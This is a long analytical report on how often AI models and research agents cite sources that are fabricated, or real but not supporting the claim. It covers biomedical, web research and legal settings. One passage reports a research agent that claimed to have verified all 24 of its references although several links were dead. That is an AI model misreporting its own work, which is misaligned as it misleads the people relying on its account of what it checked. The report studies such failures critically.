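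arXiv's rule has the harshest penalty. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced in May 2026 that authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote. After the ban, Tay explains, a peer-reviewed venue must accept a paper before the author can post it on arXiv. One offence is enough, but The Next Web reports that a section chair must confirm the decision and that authors can appeal. CERN Courier (2026) describes how arXiv finds offenders, using a detection algorithm and complaints from readers. Integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

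arXiv's code of conduct covers more than whether a source exists, because it makes authors responsible for incorrect references and misleading content however they produced them. But citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't support will rarely trigger the ban. People misreported real sources long before language models, so a misreported source is not incontrovertible evidence of AI use, though a reference to a paper that doesn't exist comes much closer.

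Some specialists want journals to treat fabricated citations and citations that are unsupported in context as separate problems. In *Citation integrity in the AI era*, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) propose a layered verification framework for journals on digestive and liver disease that covers both.

### Why an existence screen is worth running

The main argument for an existence screen is that it leaves people far less to check. Xu and colleagues' program processed 2.2 million citations and left only 2,530 for people to check, or about one in 870. A support check on the same papers would have meant comparing all 2.2 million citations with their sources. Even so, sixteen people spent about a month on the flagged references and confirmed only 739 as invalid, so about seven flags in ten were false alarms. The Grounded AI tool also made mistakes. Of the 100 publications it ranked as most suspicious,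 22 had references that turned out to be genuine and 13 remained unclear. Publishers therefore still need people to confirm each case before they punish anyone.

A fabricated reference may also indicate wider carelessness. Dietterich wrote in his announcement, reproduced by FlowingData (2026), that evidence of unchecked AI output means "we can't trust anything in the paper". Chris Graf, the research-integrity director at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors can show where an error came from, such as a translation tool, and that the rest of the paper is reliable. More often, he said, such references reflect broader problems with the content.

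Suppose that 10% of manuscripts come from careless authors and that 20% of those contain a fabricated reference, compared with 0.5% of manuscripts from careful authors. A manuscript with a fabricated reference then has an 82% chance of coming from a careless author, since 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.0045) = 0.82. A manuscript without one still has an 8.2% chance, barely below the original 10%. With these hypothetical numbers, an editor who screens for fabricated references has good reason to distrust a paper that fails but almost no new reason to trust one that passes.

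It is still unclear how strong the signal is in practice. Zhao, Topaz, Xu and their colleagues did not test whether papers with fabricated references also misreport more of their real sources. It seems likely that they do, but the higher rate among arXiv's rejected manuscripts is only indirect evidence, because moderators reject papers for many reasons.

Screening could also change what authors do. Someone who learns that a reference is fabricated can remove the claim, look for evidence, or substitute a real paper with a suitable title. Substituting a paper takes the least work and passes the screen. Officials did much the same with the school recess reference in the American children's health report. Such repairs replace fabricated references with unsupported citations, which are harder to find.

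Checks that a source exists may also become less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them, with no sign that the works themselves were published. A checker that accepts such an entry as proof will pass a fabricated reference if another paper has already cited it.

### Whether unsupported citations have risen too

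Zhao and colleagues call unsupported citations the more common problem. That fits the older evidence from medicine, where about 17% of in-text citations were wrong. Zhao's team did not measure whether the rate has changed, and the medical studies can't show this either, because the newest articles they checked date from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

There are reasons to expect a rise in misused citations. An author who lets a model suggest ten papers and deletes the two that don't exist still has eight that they may not have read. This probably happens. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with fabricated references, the real references also leaned towards prominent authors, like the fabricated ones, which suggests that models had supplied some of the real ones too. Two of the 12 reviewers whom Fang and colleagues interviewed said that they had noticed more misuse of citations or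 poorer sources in recent years. But reviewers who have heard about fake references may just be looking harder.

AI could also make citations more accurate. A model that reads the full text can find a passage in seconds, and authors who used to cite from memory might now check. There is no reliable estimate of either effect, so it is unknown whether AI has made citations more or less accurate overall.

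A rise in wrong citations would be much harder to detect than the growth in fabricated references, which programs can count across millions of papers. Suppose the share had risen from 16.9% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a team would need to compare about 2,450 citations from each period with their sources, and more if errors cluster within papers. The typical study of medical journals has been far smaller.

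## Biomedical agents: identifiers that resolve to the wrong paper

An AI agent answering a question about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had remained at about 91%, and cited PubMed number 34407296. That number leads to a real article, an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The identifier was the only error, since the 91% is roughly right and the agent named the correct trial in its text.

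The example comes from *OpenBioRQ*, which Minbyul Jeong of Upstage AI released in June 2026. Jeong checked whether each cited source existed and whether it supported the claim, so the results show how many defects an existence check alone would have missed.

The benchmark has 12,553 open biomedical questions, such as whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease. Jeong chose open questions because a model can pass a test with known answers by reproducing the expected source. Three models with publicly available weights supplied the citations: GLM-5.1 from Zhipu, Qwen3.6 from Alibaba and DeepSeek-V4. Before answering, each model could use ten tools for up to ten rounds to query public databases, including PubMed and the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov.

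The audit covered 4,863 citations, mostly PubMed numbers. The first test was whether the identifier led to a record. If it did, a model judge read the record's title and abstract and rated the claim as supported, partly supported or unsupported by the source. Jeong calls the unsupported group "wrong-paper" citations. The first judge, GLM-5.1, was also one of the models under test. Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, then judged the citations again.

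### Results of the two tests

About 35 of the 4,863 identifiers (0.7%) were fabricated. Among the real citations, the first judge found 15.9% of 4,649 unsupported, and the second found 10.6% of 4,745.

| Model | Identifiers that exist | Real citations | Unsupported, GLM-5.1 as judge | Unsupported, Opus 4.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 99.8% | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 99.6% | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
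| GLM-5.1 | 84.7% | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.3% | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The overall rates mostly reflect DeepSeek-V4, which supplied 72% of the real citations. GLM-5.1 did worst, but its 97 citations are too few to give a precise rate. As a judge, it did not score its own citations leniently.

Jeong does not report what share of the defects an existence check would catch, but it follows from the paper's figures and the formula F / (F + U). The 35 fabricated references are F. Under the first judge, U, the number of unsupported citations, is 15.9% of 4,649, or about 739:

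35 / (35 + 739) = 4.5%

Under the second judge, U is about 503 and the share is 35 / 538, or 6.5%. A perfect existence check would therefore have missed more than nine in ten defects. The first judge's figures exclude 179 citations that were neither fabricated nor judged. If those were unsupported at the same rate, the share would fall only from 4.5% to 4.4%.

The share varies a lot between models. Jeong's confidence interval for GLM-5.1's existence rate, 78.2% to 89.5%, implies a sample of about 157 identifiers, about 24 of them fabricated. GLM-5.1 would then account for two-thirds of all the fabrications but only 3% of the citations. An existence check would have caught perhaps a quarter of the defects in GLM-5.1's citations, but less than 2% of those in the other two models' citations.

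### The partly supported citations

The 15.9% leaves out citations that the source only partly supports. These were the largest group under the first judge, at 46.7%, and only 37.4% of citations had full support. The paper's main text also gives 28.1% for partial support alongside the first judge's results, but the appendix attributes that figure to Opus 4.7, a different judge, so the two figures do not conflict.

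The 28.1% may be slightly out of date. A breakdown by identifier type in the same appendix adds up to 13.4% unsupported under Opus 4.7, not 10.6%, so that part of the appendix probably predates a correction to the data. Either way, about 60% of citations had full support under Opus 4.7, so the judges disagreed much more about what counts as full support than about what counts as no support.

Opus 4.7's results resemble those of the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, in which about three in ten cited authors said their work only partly supported the claim it was cited for. Partial support is evidently common in both human and AI writing.

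Some of the partly supported citations are serious errors. Jeong had 25 of them judged again under a stricter rule, which rejected sources that were tangential, studied the wrong population or pointed in the wrong direction. Ten of the 25 were then judged unsupported. Jeong estimates that this would raise the total to about 25%. Applying the same proportion to the first judge's larger group gives about 35%, though 25 citations is a very small sample for either figure. If every partly supported citation counted as a defect, an existence check would have caught only 35 of about 2,945, or 1.2%.

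The relevant figure for medical journals is the 8.0% of quotations with major errors, and both judges gave the agents a higher error rate. This doesn't show that agents cite less accurately than people do, because the journal studies used human raters with access to the full text, and sources for open questions may be harder to find.

### Testing the judges

On a sample of 118 citations, the two judges agreed fairly well about which were unsupported, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.755. However, the first judge called about 739 citations unsupported and the second only about 503, so the second did not flag at least 236 of the citations the first did, nearly a third. Two models can also agree on a wrong verdict, especially when both have read only an abstract.

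Reading only abstracts could make the unsupported rate too high, because the evidence for a claim may be in the body of the article. Jeong had 149 citations judged again from the full text, and 16.1% were unsupported. This suggests that using abstracts did not inflate the rate much, although the sample is small enough that the true figure could be from about 11% to 23%.

A software bug inflated the number of citations marked unsupported. The program that extracted the claims had left about 11% of them as fragments of a reference, and the judge marked those citations unsupported by default because there was no claim to assess. Jeong extracted those claims again and had both judges reassess them. Each judge found 20.4% of them unsupported. The 15.9% and 10.6% figures include this correction.

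The only human check covered 50 citations. The annotator was Jeong, the paper's only listed author and not an expert, who worked from titles and abstracts without seeing the models' verdicts. Jeong found 6 citations unsupported, while GLM-5.1 flagged 18 and Opus 4.7 flagged 11. Both models had flagged five of Jeong's six, including the eye study and an environmental chemistry paper cited for a claim about myeloma, a blood cancer.

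Agreement was otherwise weak. The annotator and GLM-5.1 gave the same verdict on 36 of the 50 citations, or 72%. They would have agreed on 60.6% by chance (0.12 × 0.36 + 0.88 × 0.64), so kappa is 0.29. Kappa between the annotator and Opus 4.7 is 0.51. The sample deliberately included many citations that the models had flagged or disagreed about, so agreement would probably be higher in a random sample.

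Jeong offers two explanations. The models may be too strict, in which case the true rate is below 15.9%. Or the annotator may have accepted papers that were on the right topic but did not establish the claim, in which case an expert would have flagged more. No biomedical expert has yet checked the verdicts, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

The main result doesn't depend on a precise rate. If only 5 in 18 of GLM-5.1's unsupported verdicts were right, as the annotator's answers would imply, about 205 unsupported citations would remain. That is nearly six times the number of fabrications, and an existence check would still catch only about 15% of the defects.

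The rate also depends on what the judge is asked. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 200 claims and their PubMed sources from a system that retrieves evidence on rare diseases. A model judge found that 1.0% of the abstracts explicitly contradicted the claim. Contradiction is a much narrower test than the one used for Jeong's agents. The eye study would pass it, for example, because it doesn't mention vaccines. The 1.0% therefore doesn't show that this system cites more accurately than Jeong's agents, though it may well do so.

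### What a working PubMed number shows

PubMed assigns its numbers roughly in sequence and has tens of millions of records, so a made-up number in the right range will usually match a real article. Far fewer of the possible trial registration numbers are in use, so a made-up one will usually match nothing. This probably helps to explain why most of the fabrications that Jeong detected in GLM-5.1's answers were trial numbers. The 0.7% includes only identifiers that match no record, so agents may have made up more, including some of the PubMed numbers in the unsupported group.

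In 2023, chatbots were already giving identifiers that belonged to the wrong paper. Rao and colleagues describe a test by Alkaissi and McFarlane in which ChatGPT gave five references on a medical topic. None of the titles existed, but the PubMed numbers led to unrelated papers. When asked again, ChatGPT repeated the titles with different years and different wrong numbers. In *The Role of ChatGPT, Generative Language Models, and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with ChatGPT published in a medical education journal, ChatGPT discussed a paper that did not exist and supplied two DOIs that belonged to real articles on other subjects.

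Agents with access to search tools don't always use them. On the main set of 1,969 questions, the three models answered between 20% and 31% without calling any tool. On a harder set, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 did so more than 60% of the time. Any identifier in such an answer came from the model's memory.

The agent had named the vaccine trial, so comparing that name with the title of the eye study would have exposed the wrong citation. This takes much less work than judging whether a paper supports a claim. But the comparison is impossible if the agent gives only an identifier number, and it does not help if the agent cited the paper it intended and that paper lacks the evidence.

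Jeong's "wrong-paper" category combines these two failures, and the audit does not report how common each is. An agent that attached the wrong number to the right trial has to correct the number, while one whose intended source lacks the evidence has to find another source or change the claim.

It is hard to tell from the rest of an answer that one of its citations doesn't support the claim attached to it. Jeong compared 879 answers and found that those with an unsupported citation were about as likely as the others to meet the benchmark's requirement for real supporting evidence. Of the answers that met it despite an unsupported citation, 73% also cited a source that did support its claim. A reader who opened only that source would have no reason to suspect the other one.

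### False alarms in existence checks

Jeong's first existence test overcounted fabrications by more than a factor of ten. Databases limit how many requests a program may send, and the program had recorded refused requests as missing records. The corrected version classified each result as found, not found, or temporarily unavailable. It counted only "not found" as fabrication and retried the lookup when the result was "temporarily unavailable".

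The mistake would also have made existence checks look far more useful. With 350 supposed fabrications instead of 35, such a check would have appeared to catch about a third of all defects.

A larger error of this kind led to a published correction. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) re-examined his earlier finding that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to nothing. His checking program had read the references from PDF files, where the space between an identifier and the next word is often lost, so it looked up identifiers with extra text attached and recorded failures. Some of the supposed references were probably fragments of tables and captions.

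For the new audit, İlter took the reference lists from the papers' source files and kept "not found" separate from "not checked". He found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 939 citations that the first version had flagged was a fabrication. The first version had also missed all 13 fabricated references, including nine in papers from which it had extracted no citations.

Two of the 13 had the opposite defect from the vaccine citation. Their identifiers led to the papers they resembled, but they listed invented authors and altered the titles. One credited the well-known paper "Self-Refine" to people who did not write it and added "with GPT-4" to the title. A program that only tests whether the identifier works would pass both.

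İlter prepared his verdicts with the help of an AI assistant, and no second person checked them independently. The individual verdicts are therefore less certain than the correction, which rests largely on matching the flagged citations to real works.

### The 54% reported for mathematics

Jeong describes the low fabrication rate in biomedicine as the opposite of what other fields report, and says that almost 54% of references in mathematical writing were fabricated. The source is *ResearchMath-14K*, in which Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 90 research-level problems each and checked the references in their reasoning. They found at least one fake reference in 389 of the 720 attempts (54.0%). Of the 19,864 references, 3,492 (17.6%) were fake.

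*OpenBioRQ* itself therefore contains a quotation error. The source it cites is real and on topic and contains the number, but the number is a share of attempts, not of references. The error is major on the scale in *Understanding before verifying*.

The corrected gap, 17.6% against 0.7%, is still wide, but the difference in subject is probably not the main reason. The mathematics models had no internet access, while Jeong's agents could search PubMed. Closely related models appear in both studies. DeepSeek V4-Pro invented 20.1% of its references in mathematics, while the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model that Jeong tested invented about 0.2%. For two Qwen models of the same size, one generation apart, the figures are 21.0% and 0.4%.

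Models fabricate medical references too. In Naboulsi's experiment, they fabricated 43.5% of medical citations under a neutral prompt, 54.5% when the prompt said that citations were expected, and 14.5% when it allowed the models to decline.

Son and colleagues also found that newer models gave 5.6 times as many references per attempt as older ones, and 5.0 times as many fake ones. They suggest that developers now train models to cite what they find with search tools, and that the models keep citing when they don't have those tools. They present this as a hypothesis, since the newer models differ in other ways too. They checked only whether the references existed, so it is unknown how many of the real references in mathematics supported what the models said.

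### Citations in model-written reference answers

The worst citations in Jeong's study were in the reference answers, which a language model had written for the main set of 1,969 questions to help draft the grading checklists. Nearly all of their PubMed numbers led to real records, but in an audit of about 360 citations, the first judge found about 74% unsupported. On a sample of 147, the two judges found 73.5% and 72.8% unsupported. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, and no person checked their verdicts.

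Jeong therefore never used the reference answers as a source of correct citations. Each checklist requires an agent to cite evidence that actually supports its claims. Other benchmarks use model-written answers as an answer key. If the citations in those answers are as unreliable as the ones in Jeong's reference answers, an agent could lose marks for citing the right paper.

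## Web research agents: working links and unsupported facts

Research agents that search the open web link to the pages they cite, so a reader can open a source with one click. Chat-style search engines already offered this in early 2023. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested whether the cited pages backed the answers in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They put 1,450 questions to each of four engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) and had 34 people rate the results.

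They measured *citation recall* and *citation precision*. Recall is the share of an answer's statements about the world that are fully supported by their citations. Precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. If an answer makes ten such statements and cites sources for only two, and those citations fully support them, its precision is 100% but its recall is 20%.

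On average, recall was 51.5% and precision was 74.5%. One answer stated that the James Webb telescope had captured "the first direct image of an exoplanet" and cited a NASA page. The page is real and on topic, but it reports the first time researchers used Webb to confirm an exoplanet, a much smaller achievement.

The engines whose answers people found most helpful tended to have the lowest precision. The correlation was −0.96, but it is based on only four engines. Liu and colleagues attribute it to some engines copying text closely from the pages they cited, which kept the citations accurate but often failed to answer the question.

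### Fourteen models and three tests

Three years later, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 language models as research agents. They drew 130 questions from two public test sets, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. Each agent searched the web and wrote a report with links. A parser, which is a program that breaks up text by fixed rules, then split the report into sentences and paired each sentence with its links. Every pair went through three tests:

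1. Does the link lead to a page that opens?
2. Is the page on the same topic as the sentence? A model judge decides.
3. Does the page support the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence? A model judge decides this too.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, gives an example with a deliberate error. A sentence describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and links to an online calculus textbook. The citation passes the first two tests because the link works and the textbook covers Taylor series, but it fails the third because the textbook defines them as infinite sums.

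| Model | Working link | Relevant page | Facts supported | Failures a link check would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 1% |
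| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% | 21% |

The last column is the share of links that failed divided by the share of citations that failed the support test. It assumes that a dead link never counts as support. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159, so a link check would have found almost none of its unsupported citations. Even a relevance check would have found only about 12% of them.

Open-weight models often failed to produce a cited report. Pixtral Large produced one for 16.7% of the questions, so its support score of 51.4% covers only those questions, which were probably the easier ones. The success rates for producing reports are shares of questions, not of models, although Onweller and colleagues summarise them as "fewer than half of open-source models" succeeding.

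Those completion rates also raise a doubt about the sample size. They are all multiples of one-thirtieth, such as 16.7%, 83.3% and 93.3%, which fits 30, 60, 90 or 120 questions per model, but not 130. If there were only 30 reports per model, a few bad ones could change a score a lot. This may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22.6 points below its predecessor.

### Dead links and invented links

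A made-up web address usually leads nowhere, unlike a made-up PubMed number, so a link check is better at detecting invented web addresses than invented PubMed numbers. Rao and colleagues used the Wayback Machine to distinguish invented links from links to pages that no longer exist.

| System | Links that failed | Never archived, so probably invented | Archived, so once real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
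| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |

Across the ten systems in this comparison, 3% to 13% of links were probably invented. Four OpenAI search models together had about 110 dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of them. A slightly outdated search index would have returned some pages that once existed, so these models probably made up the addresses.

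Rao and colleagues report that research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that only had a search function. But Gemini's agent supplied 73% of the research agents' links, and OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its links, less than the average search model. The comparison therefore shows that one agent did poorly, but is weak evidence about research agents as a class.

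Rao and colleagues call their rates of invention lower bounds, but this is doubtful because, as they acknowledge, they also count a real page as invented if the archive never saved it. The error could matter most in specialised fields, whose pages the archive may be less likely to have saved.

Link failure rates also varied by subject. In a second test with questions from experts in 32 fields, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed on healthcare and medicine questions, compared with 4.0% on mathematics questions.

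### How the grading affects the support scores

In the study by Onweller and colleagues, most of the choices that could distort the support scores would make them too low.

The parser applies a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. If a paragraph has four sentences and the writer meant the link only for the last one, the parser still creates four sentence-source pairs, and three may fail the support check. The relevance score would hardly change, because neighbouring sentences usually share a topic. The rule could therefore widen the gap between relevance and support, and that gap is the study's main finding. The rule is correct when the writer meant the link to cover the whole paragraph.

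The rule matters because agents leave many sentences uncited. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia, on 50 questions. Most of its citations were sound (87.6% precision), and the larger problem was sentences without adequate support (64.5% recall). A parser that assigns citations to uncited sentences mixes unsound citations and unsupported sentences in one score.

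Scoring each link separately also lowers the result. Suppose a sentence says cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, so both citations can fail. Liu, Zhang and Liang counted both as sound in such a case, because the two pages together support the sentence.

The judge also fails a citation when it is uncertain. Some of those citations must be sound, so this too lowers the score.

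For the relevance test, the program cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues do not say whether it did the same for the support test, but their published algorithm passes the same stored text to both tests, which suggests that it did. If so, the judge would have missed any evidence further down a long page, although the opening would usually have been enough to show the topic.

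The judge may have been too strict. Onweller and colleagues do not name it, and they calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. When Leung and colleagues ran eight judges on the same pipeline, the judges wrongly rejected between 18% and 47% of the supported citations. The judges seldom accepted errors that the researchers had planted, and rejected about 86% of even the subtlest kinds. But that test used a single report full of deliberate errors, so the rates may not apply to ordinary reports.

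Strict grading can explain only part of the result. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the support test on 76.8% of its citations, so the method must pass at least 76.8% of sound citations, unless it passes unsound ones more readily. If it is equally strict with every model, the highest true rate for GPT-5.4 is:

47.7 / 76.8 = 62%

At least 38% of GPT-5.4's citations would then still be unsupported. The calculation ignores sampling error, and the assumption of equal strictness could be wrong. A model that cites long documents, or puts one link at the end of each paragraph, would lose more points than others. Even so, the grading seems unlikely to account for the whole gap between working links and supported facts.

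The researchers work at PwC, an accounting and consulting firm. PwC does not make any of the tested models, so it has no obvious reason to favour one. A large gap strengthens the case for the checking framework the paper introduces. This could have encouraged strict choices, but there is no sign that it did.

### The effect of search depth

Onweller and colleagues also tested two of the agents under seven different limits on tool calls, such as searches, ranging from 2 to 150.

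| Maximum tool calls | Facts supported, GPT-5.4 | Facts supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout, while the share of GPT-5.4's facts that were supported fell from more than three-quarters to one-sixth. Someone who monitored only the first two scores would have missed this drop.

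Onweller and colleagues report that accuracy fell by about 42% on average. This figure is in percentage points and averages drops of 61.9 for GPT-5.4 and 22.1 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its original score, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 28%.

The decline was also uneven. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only about 9 between 10 and 100, and another 20 between 100 and 150. The data therefore don't show that each extra search does similar harm.

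The samples were probably small. Onweller and colleagues don't give the number of citations at each level, but the percentages limit what it could be. For Claude Opus 4.6, the smallest counts consistent with the percentages are all below 50, and the score at two calls could be as little as four citations out of five. If it gave 50 citations at two calls and 38 at 150, the 95% margin of error on its 22-point fall would be about 19 points, even before allowing for errors that cluster within reports. GPT-5.4's fall is too large to dismiss because of small samples. Even with only 14 citations at the start and 120 at the end, the fall would be at least 39 points.

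A report with a lower share of supported citations can still contain more of them. The smallest numbers that fit GPT-5.4's scores are 11 supported citations out of 14 at two calls, and 58 out of 135 at thirty. If those are right, the longer report had about five times as many supported citations, mixed with 77 unsupported ones. A reader who checks every source might prefer the longer report, but the shorter one would be better for someone who checks none.

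Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning the model confuses facts from different pages as the number of pages grows. That is plausible, but the decline could have other causes. An agent that can search only twice may stick to simple claims that are easy to support. Deeper searches may also produce longer passages between links, which would lead the parser to assign more sentences to sources the writer didn't intend for them.

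### Public products with and without deep research

Several companies offer both an ordinary search mode and a "deep research" mode that searches for longer. In *DeepTRACE* (ICLR 2026), Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues tested both modes through the products' public websites as they stood on 27 August 2025. They used 303 questions, 168 on debated issues and 135 from experts.

Their program split each answer into statements and recorded which sources each statement cited. A model judge then decided which of the listed sources supported each statement. Citation accuracy is the overlap between the two records:

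citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

| Product | Ordinary search | Deep research or similar mode |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 31.4% | 79.1% |
| You.com | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity | 49.0% | 58.0% |
| Bing Chat and Copilot | 65.8% | 62.1% |

In three of the four products, the mode that searched more was more accurate, although the depth test might suggest the opposite. The two results can both be right, because the depth test changed only the limit on searching, while a company building a research mode can also change the model, the instructions and the way the agent stores its notes. Accuracy evidently depends on more than the amount of searching. You.com's second research mode listed about 199 sources per answer, but its accuracy was only 39.3%.

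These scores are not directly comparable with those of Onweller and colleagues. The researchers left out the pages that the program could not read, about 15% of the total, which makes the results look better than a reader's experience would be. The judge was GPT-5, and its verdicts correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62 on 100 test cases). The judge did not simply favour its own maker's products, since GPT-5 scored highest in one mode and lowest in the other.

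The study's figures for unsupported statements (relevant statements that none of the listed sources support) need more caution. They range from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. For three of the seven systems in that table, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, although the definitions don't require this. Some figures may be in the wrong column or come from the wrong formula. The paper also gives two figures for Gemini's citation accuracy, 50.3% in the table and 40.3% in the text.

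A long list of sources can also mislead, because links that work may still contribute nothing to the answer. You.com's deep research mode never cited 66.3% of the sources it listed, and Perplexity's never cited 57.5%.

### Where the support gets lost

A research system often consists of several agents that pass text to one another. In AI-Q, one agent searches the web and summarises the results, another turns the summaries into notes, and a third, the orchestrator, writes the report. Hirsch and colleagues compared samples of each agent's output with what that agent had received to find where errors began. They counted invented content and missing or incomplete citations as errors.

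Agents that handled one page at a time made few mistakes. AI-Q's extracts from single pages had errors in 3.8% of cases, while its summaries of all the pages from a search had errors in 62.0% of sentences. Its notes had an error rate of 70.8%. A second system, MS-Agent, made errors in 0.9% of its single-page summaries. This fits the idea that combining pages leads models to make mistakes, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because AI-Q also used a weaker model to write the notes than to write the report.

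The orchestrator caused 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 70% of its errors were citation mistakes, where it had the information but dropped the citation, gave an incomplete one or relied on a note that had none. The other 30% were claims that its notes did not support.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two fixes. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised recall from 64.5% to about 70%. The standard errors are around four points, so chance could account for much of the gain. Precision rose to 94.1% with the extracts and 91.0% with the instruction.

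An agent may therefore have good evidence for a claim but cite a page that doesn't support it. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, measured this in six research agents. When a cited page didn't support a claim, they searched the other pages the agent had retrieved. They called the claim misattributed if one of those pages supported it and fabricated if none did. Between 7% and 21% of claims were misattributed, and between 10% and 15% were fabricated. Misattributed claims made up between a third and two-thirds of the two combined, depending on the agent.

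The rates probably overstate how often these errors occur in everyday use, because the researchers chose tasks that tend to provoke them. The split between the two kinds of error still helps someone repairing a report, because a misattributed claim only needs a different link. Checking only the cited page isn't enough to tell the two kinds apart.

An agent's assurance that it has checked its sources doesn't guarantee that its citations are accurate. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes a test of research agents by the AI team at the phone maker Oppo. One agent listed 24 references and said it had verified all of them, but several links were dead and others led to reviews instead of the original research. The agent with the most accurate citations got nearly 66% of them right.

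### Results from later in 2026

Newer models have since replaced the leading ones that Onweller and colleagues tested, and the products in *DeepTRACE* are older still, so the scores should not be read as describing today's agents. No published study appears to have repeated the three tests on the newest models, but a few have covered parts of the question.

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested how well research agents find papers about calcium binding and extract their measurements. Five agents, including ones based on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, invented no references. Opus 4.8 found 53.7% of the references on an expert list and scored 39.9% for accuracy on the measurements. GPT-5.5 found 38.9% and scored 37.1%. An agent may have lost marks for values it never found, so the accuracy scores are not rates of unsupported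 citation. They still show that an agent can invent no references and give poor data.

Longer reasoning may make the references themselves more verifiable. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports this improvement.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from everyday use. It draws on 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. It also tests models released between February and May 2026, including GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok-4.3, on 1,000 of the users' prompts. Only 1–2% of the links were invented, by the definition Rao and colleagues used.

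Only 30–46% of claims had support from the citation directly after them. Claims without any citation count as unsupported here, so this figure is closer to recall than to precision. Some of the other claims had support from a different citation in the same answer. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% matched a page that the model had retrieved but not cited. At least 15–20% matched nothing the model had found, and these claims scored lowest for factual accuracy. The judges were small, older models, but people agreed with 93% of their verdicts in a sample.

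Invented links have therefore probably become rarer, though ordinary chats may also require easier searches than the research questions in the earlier study. No comparable pair of studies shows whether linked pages now support the claims citing them more often.

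## Court filings: real cases cited for law they do not contain

A lawyer who cites an earlier decision in a brief makes up to three claims about it:

1. The decision exists.
2. Any words in quotation marks appear in it.
3. It stands for the rule that the brief attributes to it.

Courts treat different kinds of citation error as separate defects. In *Doe v. University of North Carolina System*, a federal court ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to explain a list of errors that included, as separate items, two cases that apparently did not exist, invented quotations, and mischaracterised holdings (the points of law that a court decided). Reason's *Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI-Hallucination Errors Doesn't Entirely Satisfy Judge* reproduces the list.

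Anyone with access to a legal database can usually check whether a cited case exists by entering its volume and page number, and whether a quotation is real by searching for its words. In *An v. Archblock*, a 2025 case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the judge searched for the quotations in a motion that quoted several decisions. Skadden's *Robo-Counsel* (2025), a law firm summary, reports that they appeared in no federal or state case on Westlaw, a large legal database. Many of the motion's other citations did not support the points they were cited for, which no search would have shown. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) rejected as untrue an assurance that the authorities were "directly relevant and on point".

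### Eight bad citations to three real decisions

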